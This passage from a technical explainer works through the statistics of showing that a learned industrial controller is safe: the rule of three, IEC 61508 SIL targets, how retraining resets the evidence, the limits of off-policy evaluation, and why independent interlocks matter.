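| 2,000 (the server rooms) | 0.0015 | 13 |
| 35,000 (four years) | 0.000086 | 0.75 |
| 300,000 (34 years) | 0.00001 | 0.09 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but 2,000 hours without an event cannot rule out a rate of 13 events a year. The ENEOS controller's four years of use are much stronger evidence, although maintenance shutdowns reduce the number of hours, and the company's statement that the model had no problems is not a count of clearly defined events.

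The international standard IEC 61508 sorts automatic safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1, the least demanding, corresponds to between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour for a function that operates continuously. The bound from 2,000 clean hours is 150 times the upper end of that range.

Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour from failure-free operation alone would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years. One failure in that time would raise the total to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years. SIL 2 requires a rate ten times lower, which would take about 340 years to show even without a failure.

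The standard's figures apply to dangerous failures of safety functions, whereas the server-room record concerns temperature limits that a room can briefly exceed without injuring anyone. An ordinary controller does not have to meet a SIL if other equipment prevents accidents. The calculation matters when a plant's operators want to rely on the network itself for safety.

Thirty-four plants could together collect 300,000 hours of operation in about a year, but those hours could be combined only if the plants ran the same policy on similar equipment under similar conditions. Each plant usually needs a policy trained for its own process, and a year without trouble at one column is weak evidence that a different policy would be safe at another.

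### Why the bound may be too optimistic

The 3/n rule assumes a constant rate, but risk in a plant changes with the weather, the feed and the condition of the equipment. Suppose a controller is dangerous only during a cooling fault that is present 1 per cent of the time. A 2,000-hour trial would include about 20 hours of that fault. Even if nothing went wrong in those hours, the upper bound on the event rate during the fault would be 3/20, or 0.15 events an hour. If the fault never occurred, the trial would provide no evidence of how safe the controller is during it.

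Operating hours are also weaker evidence about the controller when operators approve every action or PID loops still run some of the machines.

Retraining creates a new policy, which may behave differently in situations that the old one handled well, so strictly the count of operating hours starts again. A controller that retrains every night, as BCOOLER did, never runs one version for more than 24 hours, and a day without events gives an upper bound of 3/24 events per hour, or three a day. Engineers can reasonably give some weight to the earlier record if they limit how much each update changes the policy and retest each new version on past problems. They have to judge how much weight to give it, because the 3/n rule doesn't determine this.

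Old plant records can't easily replace the missing hours. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate a new policy's results from data collected under another controller. A common form gives each recorded run a weight:

weight = product over all steps of π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

Each fraction compares the probabilities that the new and old policies would choose the recorded action. Bloor and colleagues point out that most industrial controllers always choose the same action in the same state. If the new policy would have chosen a different action with certainty at even one step, the weight is zero and the run provides no information about that policy.

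Some randomness in the old controller does not help much over long runs. If at each step it had a 90 per cent chance of choosing what the new policy would choose, the chance of agreement throughout a day of 288 steps would be 0.9²⁸⁸, or about one in 15 trillion. The method also assumes that the plant has not changed since the recording.

A simulator can simulate 300,000 hours of operation much faster than a plant could run them, and it can include many faults. Such testing is a good way to find dangerous behaviour, but finding none shows only that the controller is safe in the simulator.

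### Why interlocks should be independent

A plant can avoid waiting decades for evidence about the network by relying on a separate interlock to prevent accidents. An interlock is much easier to test than a network, because engineers can send it a false high temperature reading and check that it closes the feed valve. By the rule of three, 300 successful tests would show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than about once in 100 demands, provided the tests are independent and resemble real demands. Retraining the network does not change the interlock, so this evidence remains valid.

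Suppose a learning controller drives a reactor towards a dangerous temperature 13 times a year, the highest rate that is still plausible after 2,000 hours without such an excursion. If the interlock fails once in 100 demands, there will be about 0.13 accidents a year, or one every eight years, which is far too often for an explosion. If the controller causes only one excursion every ten years, the same interlock reduces accidents to one every 1,000 years. The controller must therefore be reasonably reliable too, and engineers should investigate every trip as a control failure, even when the interlock works.

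Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the controller and the interlock fail independently. Suppose one excursion in 20 happens because a temperature sensor reads too low, and the interlock uses the same sensor. The interlock would miss all of those excursions and 1 per cent of the rest, or about 6 per cent in total. With 13 excursions a year, an accident would happen about every 16 months instead of every eight years. An independent interlock therefore needs its own sensor, its own logic and its own means of shutting down the process.
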